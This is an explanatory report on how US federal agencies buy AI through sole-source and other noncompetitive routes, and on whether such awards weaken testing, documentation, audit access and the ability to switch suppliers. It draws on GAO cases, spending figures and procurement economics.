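# Sole-source government procurement and the safety assurance of public-sector AI

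## How governments buy AI without competition, and what safety assurance means

Sole-source procurement, or no-bid contracting, means buying from one supplier without inviting others to compete. Governments buy artificial intelligence (AI) this way, as they do other things, when only one company sells what an agency needs, when the agency is in a hurry, or when the purchase follows a legal route on which the usual competition rules do not apply. US federal agencies already use AI in services for veterans, weapon systems and routine administration, and they often depend on private companies to supply it.

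An agency that buys such a system has to judge whether it is safe enough to use. Safety assurance is the evidence and powers that make this judgment possible: tests of the system, documentation of how the supplier built it, access for auditors, and the practical ability to leave the supplier. People disagree about whether a sole-source award weakens any of these. The answer depends partly on what purchasing law requires of an agency and what it leaves to the agency's discretion.

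### Open competition and its seven exceptions

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 (CICA) requires executive agencies, by default, to obtain "full and open competition", meaning that every responsible source may submit a sealed bid or a competitive proposal. A responsible source is, roughly, a company with the money, capacity, track record and integrity to perform the contract. Part 6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts, sets out how contracting officers apply the statute.

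Congress made competition the default to lower prices, improve quality, encourage innovation and give the public confidence that agencies award contracts on merit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards* (2026). But competition takes time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that Defense Department competitions in fiscal years 2019 to 2022 took an average of 31 days from solicitation to award, but 322 days for high-value contracts.

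A competition can count as full and open even if some bidders are excluded. Agencies may reserve a purchase for small businesses. They may also exclude a particular supplier to build up a second one, if the agency head finds, for example, that this would keep a reliable source continuously available. An agency worried about depending on one AI company could therefore lawfully exclude that company from a competition to keep a rival in business.

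Congress also wrote seven exceptions into the Act. For civilian agencies, the U.S. Code lists "only one responsible source" first, and agencies rely on it far more than on any other. It applies when only one responsible source can supply what the agency needs and no other type of product or service would meet that need. An office that wants one company's chatbot therefore has to explain why a different one would not do, even if nobody else sells that chatbot.

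The law lists circumstances that meet this test. One is an unsolicited research proposal with a unique idea that the government cannot get elsewhere. Another is a follow-on contract for a major system or highly specialized equipment, when switching suppliers would duplicate costs that competition could not recover or cause unacceptable delay. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard may also use the follow-on ground for highly specialized services. Brand-name purchases also fall under this exception.

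The Army Corps of Engineers made a noncompetitive award for running and developing HURREVAC, a program that emergency managers use when deciding whether to evacuate ahead of a hurricane. The Corps justified the award by saying the company was the "only vendor with technical operational knowledge of the program". Whoever already works on a program tends to gain that knowledge, so an early purchase can supply the justification for later ones. Congress has recently made one kind of follow-on award easier for defense. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a provision that expands the department's power to give a sole-source production contract to a company that won the original work competitively. The power now covers all commercial products and services, rather than only "innovative" ones.

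The exception for "unusual and compelling urgency" applies when the government would suffer serious injury unless it could limit the number of companies it approaches. Neither the statute nor the FAR lists the situations that qualify, and no one has to declare a disaster first. Agencies have used it for respirators during the COVID-19 pandemic, for hurricane response and for preparations for the nation's 250th anniversary. They also use it for bridge contracts, which keep an existing supplier in place when a new award is delayed.

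An agency that cites urgency must still ask for offers from as many sources as practicable. The contract may last no longer than the urgent need, or than the time it takes to arrange a competitive replacement, and it may not exceed one year unless the agency head finds exceptional circumstances. An agency cannot justify using any of the exceptions by citing poor planning or money that is about to expire.

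The public-interest exception is the most loosely worded, but it has the strictest procedure. The agency head must personally decide, in writing, that competition for the purchase would not serve the public interest, and must notify Congress at least 30 days before the award. The decision cannot cover a whole class of purchases, although Congress has waived that restriction for certain munitions contracts connected with Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel.

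The other four exceptions are narrower:

- An agency may favor a supplier to preserve industrial or research capacity, or to hire an expert for litigation.
- A treaty or a paying foreign government may dictate the supplier.
- A statute may authorize or require a particular source, as several small-business programs do.
- Competition may give way where disclosing the agency's needs would compromise national security. The fact that the work is classified does not suffice, so a classified AI project gets no automatic pass.

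### The justification and approval

An agency that uses an exception must usually explain itself in a document called a justification and approval. CICA prescribes six contents:

1. a description of what the agency needs;
2. the exception it relies on, with reasons drawn from the contractor's qualifications or the nature of the purchase;
3. a determination that the expected cost is fair and reasonable;
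4. a description of any market survey, or the reasons for not doing one;
5. a list of the companies that expressed interest in writing;
6. any steps the agency may take to remove barriers to competition before it buys again.

None of the six is about safety. The FAR expands the list to twelve, adding items such as a certification of accuracy and an account of efforts to find other bidders, but none of these is about safety either. An agency could write a complete and lawful justification for an AI system without recording whether anyone had tested it. It could mention testing when describing its needs, but it is not required to.

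A sole-source justification explains why an agency did not hold a competition, and a purchase open to all bidders doesn't need one. Any safety requirements belong in the solicitation and the contract, so readers should not infer much from their absence in the justification. The gap still matters because the justification is often the only public explanation of a sole-source purchase, and it may not cover safety.

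Public-interest awards require the agency head's written determination instead of a justification document. Most awards that a statute authorizes need no justification either, but large ones under the Small Business Administration's 8(a) program do.

Who signs depends on the contract's value, including any options to extend it. A December 2025 defense law steeply raised the Defense Department's thresholds. McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA* lists the new thresholds for senior officials, and Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) gives the proposed limit for contracting officers.

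| Official who approves | Civilian agencies | Defense Department, under the new thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officer | up to $900,000 | up to $10 million |
| Advocate for competition | up to $20 million | up to $100 million |
| Head of the procuring activity | up to $90 million | up to $500 million |
| Senior procurement executive | above $90 million | above $500 million |

The advocate for competition is an official whose job is to challenge barriers to competition within the agency. A $9 million sole-source contract for an AI system would need that official's approval at the Department of Veterans Affairs, while under the proposed rule the contracting officer making the award could approve it alone at the Defense Department.

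Agencies must publish the justification within 14 days after the award, or within 30 days if they relied on urgency. Only a brand-name justification has to appear earlier, with the solicitation. Officials remove the supplier's proprietary information and post the document on SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for at least 30 days. They may withhold it if publication would create a security risk. Outsiders therefore tend to learn the reasons for a sole-source award after the contract is signed, although a company that wanted the work can file a bid protest.

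### Routes outside the rule

CICA's competition requirement does not cover much of federal buying, so those purchases do not need one of the seven exceptions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions and 44 related contracts and agreements at four agencies, and found that the agencies used a wide range of purchasing methods. The sample was too small to show how common each method is.

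Congress has given certain agencies the power to sign other transaction agreements, which are not procurement contracts and are often used for prototypes. Most of the FAR does not apply to these agreements. Nor does CICA, so agencies do not have to invoke a CICA exception or write a CICA justification. GAO found that some agencies used such agreements to develop their more advanced AI.

An agency can place a task order under an existing umbrella contract, such as the catalogs of preapproved suppliers that the General Services Administration (GSA) manages for the whole government. In theory, suppliers already competed when the government set up the umbrella contract, so each order follows lighter rules. This reasoning is weaker when the contract predates the product, because companies that competed years ago to provide general IT services were not competing to supply a language model that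 did not yet exist.

An agency may change a contract without a new competition if the change stays within the contract's original scope. A supplier could use such a change to add an AI feature to software the agency already uses. GAO found several cases where companies introduced AI capabilities to agencies that had not specifically required AI, though it did not attribute these cases to contract modifications.

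Simplified procedures cover most purchases below $350,000, but the ceiling for commercial products and services is $9 million. Much AI is commercial software, so the higher ceiling is more relevant here.

Each of these routes has its own rules, and some purchases made through them are competitive. Current policy pushes agencies toward these routes. GAO describes 2025 changes that direct agencies to buy commercial products where they can and, under certain circumstances, to use GSA's catalogs and other government-wide contracts.

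An archived edition of the FAR's *Part 6--Competition Requirements* defined a sole-source acquisition as a contract that an agency makes "after soliciting and negotiating with only one source". This differs from an open competition that draws a single bid. The agency ends up with one offer in both cases, but in an open competition it has to publish its requirements in advance, and the bidder has to write its offer without knowing that it has no rivals.

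An agency can also make separate deals with several suppliers. Suppose it signs agreements with four AI developers without asking them to bid against each other. Each agreement might be a sole-source award, so a count of awards would show four failures of competition. Yet the agency can compare the four systems in use and drop the worst. It may find it easier to leave a supplier than an agency that held a single competition and gave everything to the winner.

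### How much the government buys this way

In fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts. Almost $278 billion of that, or 35%, went to contracts awarded without full and open competition. The Congressional Research Service found that this share was between 31% and 38% in every year from 2015 on.

Agencies awarded about $271 billion of the noncompetitive money under CICA's seven exceptions. The "only one responsible source" exception accounted for more than $199 billion, or roughly 73%, and urgency accounted for $4.0 billion. The other five exceptions together accounted for some $68 billion.

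In the first half of fiscal year 2026, agencies then committed $18.4 billion under the urgency exception, more than four times the total for the whole previous year. Homeland Security accounted for nearly all of the increase, committing $16.9 billion, up from $585.5 million in all of 2025. The rest of the government committed about $1.5 billion, close to its earlier pace. Even the Homeland Security surge is well below the pandemic peak of $40.8 billion in 2021.

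Competition also appears to have lost some ground when measured by the number of awards instead of dollars. Washington Technology's *Sole-source awards are down, but their share of the pie is not* (2026) compared January through July 2026 with the same months of 2025. Noncompetitive awards fell by 20%, while all awards fell by 32%.

For its dollar totals, the Congressional Research Service sorted contracts by whether the agency had recorded an exception to competition, and it treated a blank entry as full and open competition. Under that method, a solicitation that was open to all but drew only one bid would normally count as competitive. The 35% therefore measures how often agencies declined to invite competition. The share of federal money that went to companies with no rival is probably higher.

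All of these figures also cover every kind of purchase, including ship repairs and aircraft as well as software. No public tally seems to separate competitive from noncompetitive spending on AI. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts federal AI contracts in 2026 at $7.2 billion in committed funds and $91.8 billion in potential value, with the Defense Department responsible for about $90 billion, but these totals do not show how agencies chose the suppliers. The closest to an AI-specific sole-source figure is a single entry in *Small Business AI Spending FY 2022*, a survey by the market-research company GovWin IQ. It lists three sole-source task orders, together worth $17 million, for the part of the Food and Drug Administration that oversees medical devices. One entry is not enough to estimate the sole-source share of AI spending, which could be well above or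 well below 35%.

The question matters most for the Defense Department. It has by far the largest AI contracts in the Brookings figures, and its contracting officers would also gain the most freedom to approve sole-source awards.

### What the FAR overhaul changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR that would keep only what statute requires or what is otherwise necessary for simplicity, effective purchasing, or protecting economic and security interests. That June the FAR Council, the group of agencies that maintains the rulebook, issued a new Part 6 as a model "deviation", a temporary text for agencies to adopt while the formal rule is pending. Nearly all agencies have adopted the deviations. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the new Part 6 made no substantive change, probably because the exceptions and the justification process are set by statute,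 which the Council cannot repeal.

The overhaul removed a paragraph on the one-source exception under which agencies generally had to publish a notice of the planned award and consider any bids, proposals or capability statements they received. A capability statement is a short document in which a company explains that it could also do the work. This may be how an agency about to buy an AI system from the only supplier it knows finds a second one.

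The duty itself remains. The new text, which the FAR Council publishes as *FAR Overhaul*, requires agencies to consider every capability statement they receive, and this now applies to most of the exceptions, not just the one-source exception. The justification must also record whether the agency published a notice under Part 5 of the FAR, which governs publicity, and which exemption applies if it did not. But the direct instruction no longer appears where an officer planning a sole-source award would look for it. Its removal reduces clarity more than it changes the law, though it may still affect a busy office.

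The line-by-line comparison in Schwabe's *Redline 48 CFR FAR Part 6* (2025) shows that the new rulebook also omits the old one's warning that contracting without competition, outside the permitted exceptions, was "a violation of statute". The statute hasn't changed, so such contracting is still unlawful.

Formal rulemaking began on June 23, 2026, when the FAR Council published the first four of twelve planned proposals. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that also sets AI purchasing policy, described them as the first of three releases (OMB, 2026). Part 6 is grouped with six other parts (Federal Register, *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-002*, 2026), and comments on the substance were due by July 23. The proposal keeps the shorter text, states the limits and justification rules separately for each exception, and adopts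 the higher approval levels for defense.

Two related proposals also bear on sole-source buying. The draft of Part 5 would still require agencies to post awards on SAM.gov but would make public announcements of large awards optional (National Law Review, *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, 2026). A later batch, covered in Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, includes Part 13 on small purchases and Part 16 on task orders. Those two parts may matter more for AI than Part 6 does, because agencies can buy so much AI through them.

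Wiley reported in June that observers widely expected final rules to take effect during 2026. Part 6 was still a proposal in mid-October, when FedScoop's commentary *The government is asking industry to help rewrite how it buys technology* (2026) urged companies to accept the government's invitation.

### The four parts of safety assurance

The law described so far does not specify what an agency would need to trust an AI system. For example, an agency that pays disability benefits might buy a tool that reads claims and recommends that a caseworker approve, refuse or re-examine each one. OMB would probably class the tool as high-impact AI, its term for systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services.

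**Testing** means finding out how often the tool is wrong, and for whom. The agency could run it on several thousand old claims whose correct outcome it already knows, then count the mistaken refusals overall and among groups such as older applicants or people with rare conditions. GAO notes that test data should be representative and plentiful enough to give statistically meaningful results. The agency also needs the right to test again after launch, because a model's performance may degrade over time and the supplier may replace the model with a newer version.

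**Documentation** is the written record that lets someone other than the supplier understand the system. It covers which claims the supplier trained the system on, which version is running, what errors the supplier already knows about, and what each update changed. Members of Congress and others have told GAO they are concerned that suppliers may train models on flawed data. If the benefits tool learned from a decade of decisions in which caseworkers wrongly refused a certain kind of claim, it would look very accurate when tested against those decisions, and a reviewer could find the problem only from the training record.

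**Audit access** lets people outside the purchasing office check the work. An inspector general, the independent official who investigates an agency, might want to see the log of every recommendation, rerun the tests and question the supplier's engineers. The supplier may regard some of this information as a trade secret, so the auditor's access can depend on what the agency wrote into the contract.

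**Exit** is the ability to stop using the supplier without interrupting benefits. The agency would need its claims data and decision records back in a usable form, along with either another supplier or enough trained caseworkers to take over. An agency is in vendor lock-in when changing suppliers costs so much that it cannot credibly threaten to do so. Data rights, the government's contractual rights to use, share and keep data, code, models and outputs, strongly affect how easy it is to change suppliers. These rights can be limited when the agency buys AI as a service, which officials described to GAO as an arrangement where the supplier provides outputs on an ongoing basis. When such a contract ends, the agency may have years of past recommendations but no way to produce new ones.

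Exit matters for safety because the other three parts depend on it. If the supplier of the benefits tool refuses a new round of tests after an update, the agency's strongest response is to threaten to change suppliers, which works only if it is able to do so.

Some argue that competition protects safety because an agency with several bidders can compare their systems and insist on testing, documentation, and access and exit rights before it commits to one. Defenders of sole-source awards respond that they can be as safe or safer, since the agency can choose a supplier whose work it already knows and spend the time it saves on examining the system. Others think the award method matters less than the terms of the contract and whether the agency has staff with the expertise to enforce them.

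## The case that competition protects safety

The argument that competition protects safety depends on the agency being free to give its contract to another supplier, and parts of the argument are older than the AI industry.

Senators William Cohen and Carl Levin introduced CICA with several colleagues, as Levin recalled in the Congressional Record (1994). GAO later concluded that agencies at the time often made unnecessary sole-source awards. In a conference report that the CIA's *Competition in Contracting Act* (1984) passed on to agency staff, House and Senate negotiators called it "unconscionable" that agencies rushed into sole-source contracts at the end of the fiscal year to avoid returning money to the Treasury.

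The negotiators accepted that a follow-on award to an existing supplier sometimes made sense, but only if the supplier had won the original work through some form of competition. They did not want agencies to use such awards to keep obsolete "computer systems and software" in use. Any noncompetitive contract above $100,000 also needed approval from a second official, the advocate for competition. Consumer prices have roughly tripled since then, while the civilian threshold is now nine times as high and the proposed defense threshold a hundred times as high.

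The drafters argued mainly from cost, fairness and good planning. Critics of recent AI purchases have also raised safety concerns. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to a Defense Department award to Elon Musk's company xAI for its chatbot, Grok (*Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025). She urged the department to "avoid consolidation that can lead to higher prices, concentration of risk" and less innovation. Her office also complained that Grok lacked customary safety filters, and warned that the department might find it hard to switch suppliers later if the contract did not limit xAI's use of government data. The award was one of four that July, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, so it did not leave the department with a single supplier.

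Warren's complaints about competition and safeguards could both be right even if neither problem explains the other. Connecting them requires showing how rival suppliers change what an agency gets, and there are four plausible ways. Rivals give the agency bargaining power over contract terms. Having to submit a written proposal makes suppliers disclose information they might otherwise withhold. Testing several systems side by side can expose weaknesses that testing one alone would miss. Companies that lose also have a reason to check the award.

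### Bargaining over safety terms

Suppose an agency wants auditors to have access to an AI system's logs and to the engineers who built it. Access is worth $3 million to the agency because of the mistakes the auditors would catch. Providing it costs the supplier $1 million, including staff time and the risk of exposing trade secrets.

If several suppliers with similar costs want the contract, they can undercut each other until the price of access falls close to $1 million. No supplier will go lower, because it would lose money. The agency then pays about $1 million for something worth $3 million.

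A lone supplier doesn't face this pressure, but it still has something to gain from a deal. Access is worth $3 million to the agency and costs the supplier $1 million to provide, so the two sides have $2 million to share. With equal bargaining power they split this evenly, and the price is $2 million. If the supplier gets a share *s* of the gain, the price in millions of dollars is 1 + 2*s*. A supplier with nearly all the bargaining power would charge just under $3 million, so the agency would still be slightly better off paying than going without.

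The lack of rivals has therefore cost taxpayers $1 million but has not reduced safety. This is a problem for the argument that competition protects safety, which people often make as though a company with no competitors would simply refuse to sell access. A supplier gives up profit if it refuses to sell access for more than it costs to provide.

Access disappears only if there is another problem, such as the agency having too little money, undervaluing access, or not thinking to ask for it. The table shows what happens in each case if the lone supplier asks for $2 million.

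| The agency's position | Rivals bid the price down to about $1 million | A lone supplier asks for $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that access is worth $3 million and can pay | Buys access | Buys access, but pays $1 million more |
| Has only $1.5 million | Buys access | Goes without, unless the supplier lowers its price |
| Thinks access is worth $1.5 million | Buys access | Goes without, unless the supplier lowers its price |
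| Thinks access is worth $500,000 | Goes without | Goes without |
| Does not think to ask | Goes without, unless a bidder offers it | Goes without, unless the supplier offers it |

Even an agency with only $1.5 million might get access, since the supplier would make $500,000 by accepting that sum and nothing by refusing. The supplier would need a reason to hold out, such as doubt that the budget is really so small or fear that its other customers will demand the same discount.

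An agency is more likely to run short of money as it seeks more safeguards. If it wanted four safeguards with the same value and cost as audit access, it would pay about $4 million if suppliers competed and $8 million if there were only one supplier. With $5 million, it could buy all four in a competition but only two from a sole supplier.

A purchasing office may also value audit access less than the public would. If a benefits tool wrongly refuses people, they bear most of the harm, while the office pays for audit access from its own budget. Competition helps if the amount the office is willing to pay lies between the competitive price and the lone supplier's price, but not if it is less than access costs to provide.

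An agency that doesn't think to ask for a safety measure could learn about it from a bidder. A company that keeps unusually good logs, for example, has a strong incentive to explain why logs matter. But the Senate text behind CICA directed agencies to evaluate proposals solely on the factors in the solicitation, so a bidder may get no credit for offering something the agency didn't list. The agency therefore has to learn about the measure early enough to change the solicitation.

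This argument assumes that at least one rival would grant access at a reasonable price. If every AI company refuses to show auditors its training data, having four bidders instead of one doesn't help the agency get that access. The agency also loses its bargaining power once it signs a contract, so if it hasn't secured audit access by then, it has to negotiate with a single supplier.

### Written proposals and side-by-side tests

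An agency that holds an open competition has to put its requirements in writing, and companies have to answer in writing. If the agency buying the disability-benefits tool asks in its solicitation which past claims the supplier trained the tool on and what errors the supplier already knows about, a bidder that leaves the answers blank may lose to one that fills them in. The agency can also write the winner's answers into the contract and hold the company to them.

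An agency can put the same questions to a sole supplier. But if that supplier declines to answer, the agency has to drop the project, start again or proceed without the answer, whereas in a competition it could mark the company down and choose another.

But a competition doesn't guarantee that the agency asks good questions. CICA's negotiators wanted agencies to describe what they need in functional terms where practical, so that companies could propose their own solutions. For the benefits tool, that might mean asking for a system that wrongly refuses no more than 2% of valid claims, and leaving the design to the bidders. Bidders would then have reason to provide evidence about accuracy, but the agency would have to ask separately about training data and how the tool behaves after an update.

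Comparing tools can reveal things that suppliers do not know about their own products. Suppose the agency runs one tool on 5,000 old claims that caseworkers should have approved, and the tool refuses 300 of them, or 6%. An official may not be able to tell from this figure alone whether the result is bad or about as good as the technology gets. If a second tool refuses 150 of the same claims, the official learns that many of the first tool's errors are avoidable. The agency can then read the claims that only the first tool refused, and may find, say, that it fails on handwritten medical records.

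Two tools can also share a flaw, for instance if both suppliers trained their tools on the same mistaken decisions. An agency that compares written proposals without running the systems learns which company describes its product better, but not which product is safer.

An agency can get much of the benefit of comparison without an open competition. It could give the old claims to experienced caseworkers and see how often they err, or take short trial licenses from two companies. This part of the argument supports testing against an alternative, and a competition is one convenient way to get one.

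### How a bid protest works

CICA's negotiators thought that the duty to compete needed a "strong enforcement mechanism" and that companies wrongly shut out of contracts deserved relief. They strengthened the bid protest, which lets a company object to a solicitation or an award.

Only an "interested party" may file, meaning an actual or prospective bidder whose direct economic interest the award would affect. A company that could have done the work and wanted to can usually challenge a sole-source contract.

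The company can take its protest to the agency, to GAO or to the Court of Federal Claims. The Congressional Research Service describes the agency route as informal and GAO as generally faster and cheaper than the court. A company that loses at GAO can usually still go to the court, but one that starts in court typically cannot go to GAO afterwards.

A timely protest to the agency or GAO generally triggers an automatic stay, which means the agency must delay the award or, if it has already awarded the contract, the supplier must stop work. The agency can let work continue on an awarded contract if it finds that urgent and compelling circumstances, or the best interests of the United States, require it. The Court of Federal Claims offers no automatic stay, so a company there has to ask for an injunction. The judge considers, among other things, whether the company is likely to win and whether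 it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.

The stay matters because a contract becomes harder to undo as work proceeds. Before 1984, agencies resisted GAO's remedies by pointing to the expense of ending a contract already under way. CICA's negotiators therefore wanted agency heads to weigh the cost of a possible remedy before letting work continue on the ground that it served the government's best interest.

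GAO then asks whether the agency acted reasonably and followed the law. In sole-source cases, it focuses on whether the justification gives adequate reasons. The court applies essentially the same test and can set aside a decision that lacks a rational basis or breaks the rules. The court's orders are binding. GAO only makes recommendations, but agencies nearly always follow them. In its latest annual report, from November 2026, GAO found no agency that had failed to fully carry out a recommendation during fiscal year 2026.

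GAO received 1,688 cases in fiscal year 2025, decided 380 on their merits, and sustained 53 of those, or 14% (GAO, 2025). That rate understates what protests achieve, because many agencies correct their mistakes before GAO issues a decision. When those corrections are counted, protesters got some relief in 52% of cases. Agencies do not have to report why they made these corrections, so outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, made a purchase safer.

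Companies' bid protests also fell 40% between 2016 and 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Bid protests hit decade-low and undermine calls for 'loser pays' reforms* (2025). The drop could mean that agencies are making fewer mistakes or that companies have become less willing to challenge a customer, and the totals alone can't be used to tell which.

### What a protest can and cannot catch

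GAO's *Career Systems Development Corporation* (2018) concerned a Labor Department training center in Kentucky where at-risk young people live while they study. The operator had won its contract competitively, and after the contract expired in 2011 the department kept the company on through a series of sole-source extensions. On January 30, 2018, the department announced another and invited other companies to submit capability statements by February 7. It signed the justification and awarded the $25.9 million contract the next day.

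Career Systems, a rival operator, submitted its statement on February 6, before the deadline, and then protested. The department called its own invitation a "mere formality". GAO disagreed and sustained this part of the protest, because the department could not have known that only one company was capable before reading the other companies' statements. The protest also revealed that the justification wrongly stated that the department had not posted any notice.

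Safety came up in the case only as a reason for limiting competition. The department defended the award by arguing that closing the center would put "1000 children and young adults' wellbeing and safety at risk". GAO accepted that the center had to stay open without interruption. It did not examine whether the existing operator ran the center safely, because the legal question was whether anyone else could take over smoothly.

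The victory was also limited. The department had overridden the stay, so the existing operator continued during the protest. GAO recommended that the department assess Career Systems' capability and then decide whether it still had grounds for a sole-source award. GAO added that the department might consider the urgency exception, which does not require an agency to read capability statements.

GAO and the Court of Federal Claims also focus on the agency's reasons and procedures in other sole-source cases. The Congressional Research Service describes two examples. GAO sustained a protest because a defense agency had bought fruit and vegetables for military stores without writing a justification or approaching enough suppliers. The court rejected a protest after the Army Corps of Engineers hired a single company to clear tornado debris in Kentucky. The Corps had documented that even the quickest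 competition would take at least 30 days, and the court found that reasonable.

A protest can also fail before anyone examines the agency's reasons for a sole-source award. GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) arose from a $75.65 million task order that a Defense Department agency gave to Amazon Web Services without competition, to move a Navy command's systems into a new cloud. The agency stated that, of the companies on the umbrella contract, only Amazon could do this without operational risk. It estimated that using another provider would cost $75 million and cause at least 36 months of delay.

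G2 Ops, a small business that was supporting the existing cloud, argued that the agency's market research was flawed. GAO dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because G2 Ops was not on the umbrella contract and so could not have received the order. GAO therefore never decided whether the agency was right about Amazon. It denied a separate claim that the agency had to give G2 Ops the work because the company had developed the technology under a federal research program. A company on the umbrella contract could have brought the market research complaint, but only because the order exceeded $35 million, the threshold above which GAO can generally hear protests over Defense Department task orders.

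This weakens the policing argument, particularly in the case of AI, because agencies can buy much of it through umbrella contracts. A young AI company with a safer product but no place on such a contract would be in the same position as G2 Ops.

Protests do more for safety when they can enforce the rules of a competition. The 2025 GAO report describes an Air Force purchase of portable satellite terminals that drew four proposals. The solicitation required terminals to be certified by an Army command for use with a military satellite network, and the Air Force confirmed to bidders that they needed the certificate by the time they submitted their proposals. ATP Gov bid about $300 million with a certified terminal. The Air Force chose a rival that bid about $180 million, although the rival still had to modify its terminal and have it certified again.

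ATP protested and won. An agency could write a comparable rule for AI, such as requiring an independent laboratory to have tested the model before bids are due, although certification of the kind ATP relied on is not a safety test. A bidder that had paid for the test would then have a strong motive to object if the agency chose a company that hadn't. A sole-source purchase has no losing bidders. An excluded company can dispute the reasons for its exclusion, but it has no proposal of its own to compare with the winner's.

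The Air Force nevertheless kept the terminals it had chosen. ATP had filed too late to trigger the automatic stay, and when GAO asked for a new evaluation, the Air Force argued that changing course by then would be too costly and slow. It was the only agency that year to refuse a GAO recommendation. The case supports the claim that rivals notice broken requirements, but it also shows that noticing may not be enough to get those requirements enforced. Even with four offers, an agency can still choose the cheaper product over the one that meets its own rule.

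The people an unsafe system would harm cannot use this process. A veteran whose claim the benefits tool wrongly refuses has no direct economic interest in who wins the contract, and neither does a civil-rights group or an outside researcher who has found a flaw in the model. They have to rely on a competitor, which will object when it expects to gain but has good reason to keep quiet if its own product has the same flaw.

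## The case that direct awards can be as safe or safer

Competitive procurement is slow, and bid protests make it slower. Defenders of direct awards consider this delay a safety problem because an agency has to keep using its old system while the competition runs. They also argue that nobody can fully specify a product that changes every few months, and that a competition is pointless if only one company can do the work.

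### What delay costs

The Congressional Research Service's 322-day average for high-value competitive defense contracts excludes the time an agency spends beforehand working out what it needs. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award. They blamed market-research requirements and an approval process that can take a year, and said agencies buying at this pace no longer get anything innovative.

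Officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed thought traditional timelines suit AI badly. Staff of the Army's Project Linchpin, which provides AI infrastructure, said it makes little sense to develop an AI system for five years and then simply maintain it. Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Transportation Department, estimated that model capabilities double about every seven months (Bennet, 2026, *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies*). At that rate, they would almost triple during a 322-day competition and grow more than tenfold in two years. If the solicitation named a particular model, the agency could buy one that its supplier was about to retire.

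Whether the delay harms anyone depends on how the old system compares with the new tool. Suppose the benefits agency handles 100,000 valid claims a year, and its caseworkers wrongly refuse 6% of them without the tool but would refuse only 4% with it. A 322-day wait would cause about 1,760 wrong refusals. But if the tool would have raised the error rate to 8%, the same wait would prevent about 1,760. The agency can't tell which is true until it tests the tool, so the argument from delay supports buying quickly and then testing before use. If a direct award saved nine months and the agency spent two of them testing, it would still finish seven months early.

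But an agency doesn't have to use the time that way. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help local communities plan for natural disasters, and its officials told GAO that they would have missed key deadlines if they had awarded a new contract. They used an existing one instead, which limited the AI terms they could add, so they could not require the supplier to test the system after the award. The case shows how an agency in a hurry can lose a safeguard, although using an existing contract isn't the same as skipping competition.

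The lead times are also weaker evidence for direct awards than they appear. Competitive defense contracts of all sizes took only 31 days on average, so much of the delay seems to come with large purchases rather than with competition itself. These averages don't show how long a direct award would take, either. Market research and approvals, the two causes of delay that VA leaders named, can slow sole-source awards too, since these usually need an approved justification. The officials GAO interviewed wanted faster purchasing, which doesn't necessarily require less competition.

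### Auctions and negotiations

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what happens in every situation that could arise. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis studied how a buyer should handle this, using building construction as their main example. In their model, the buyer first decides how much to spend on the design. A more detailed design costs more but is less likely to need changes later.

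The buyer then chooses how to pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder keeps any money it saves, so it has a strong reason to keep costs down. But if the design has to change, the two sides must renegotiate, and the builder knows better than the buyer what the change will cost. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays the builder's costs and a fee. The builder has little reason to economize, but also little reason to resist changes. Bajari and Tadelis concluded that simple projects suit detailed designs and fixed prices, while complex ones suit looser designs and cost-plus payment.

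Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), in *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement*, applied similar reasoning to the choice of supplier. Auctions work well with fixed prices because bidders can compete on a single number for a well-defined job, but they work less well when the design has gaps. An auction bidder who notices a gap has a reason to keep quiet, bid low and charge for the correction later, whereas a builder already chosen for negotiations can help the buyer improve the design.

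"Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement" examines private contracts for nonresidential buildings in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Owners negotiated with a contractor in nearly half of the cases, and were more likely to do so when the project was complex. They were spending their own money and could have held an auction, so their choices suggest that negotiation has advantages. But the data don't measure whether negotiation led to better buildings. The finding also may not carry over to government, because an official who hires a friend does so at taxpayers' expense.

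A negotiated contract is cheaper than a competitive one if the total extra cost of later changes under the competitive contract is greater than the amount competition takes off the initial price. Suppose competition saves the benefits agency $1 million at the start, but each change then costs $150,000 more. If the supplier updates the model every three months and each update requires one change to the contract, there will be eight changes in two years, and the negotiated contract will be $200,000 cheaper. If the supplier updates it every six months, there will be four changes, and the competitive contract will be $400,000 cheaper.

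Some of those changes would concern safety. The agency might discover that the tool misreads handwritten medical records and want the supplier to add a warning, keep better logs or run another test. If each request leads to a dispute over price, officials may stop making them. A supplier that expects to be paid for extra work and hopes to get more of it is likely to be more cooperative.

Some of what GAO heard fits this argument. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated AI systems it reviewed said the quality of a supplier's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. The VA also hired a single company to develop AI that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. All the ways a veteran might express such thoughts would be hard to list in advance, so the VA and the developer would probably need to revise the system as they learned.

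Construction is a poor comparison for a commercial chatbot. A building's owner usually decides what to change, but an AI company may replace its model for all customers at once, whether or not a particular agency wants the new version. The agency can't specify what the update will contain, but it can write a contract that requires advance notice, time to test and continued access to the old version in the meantime. It could ask for these terms as easily in a competition as in a sole-source negotiation.

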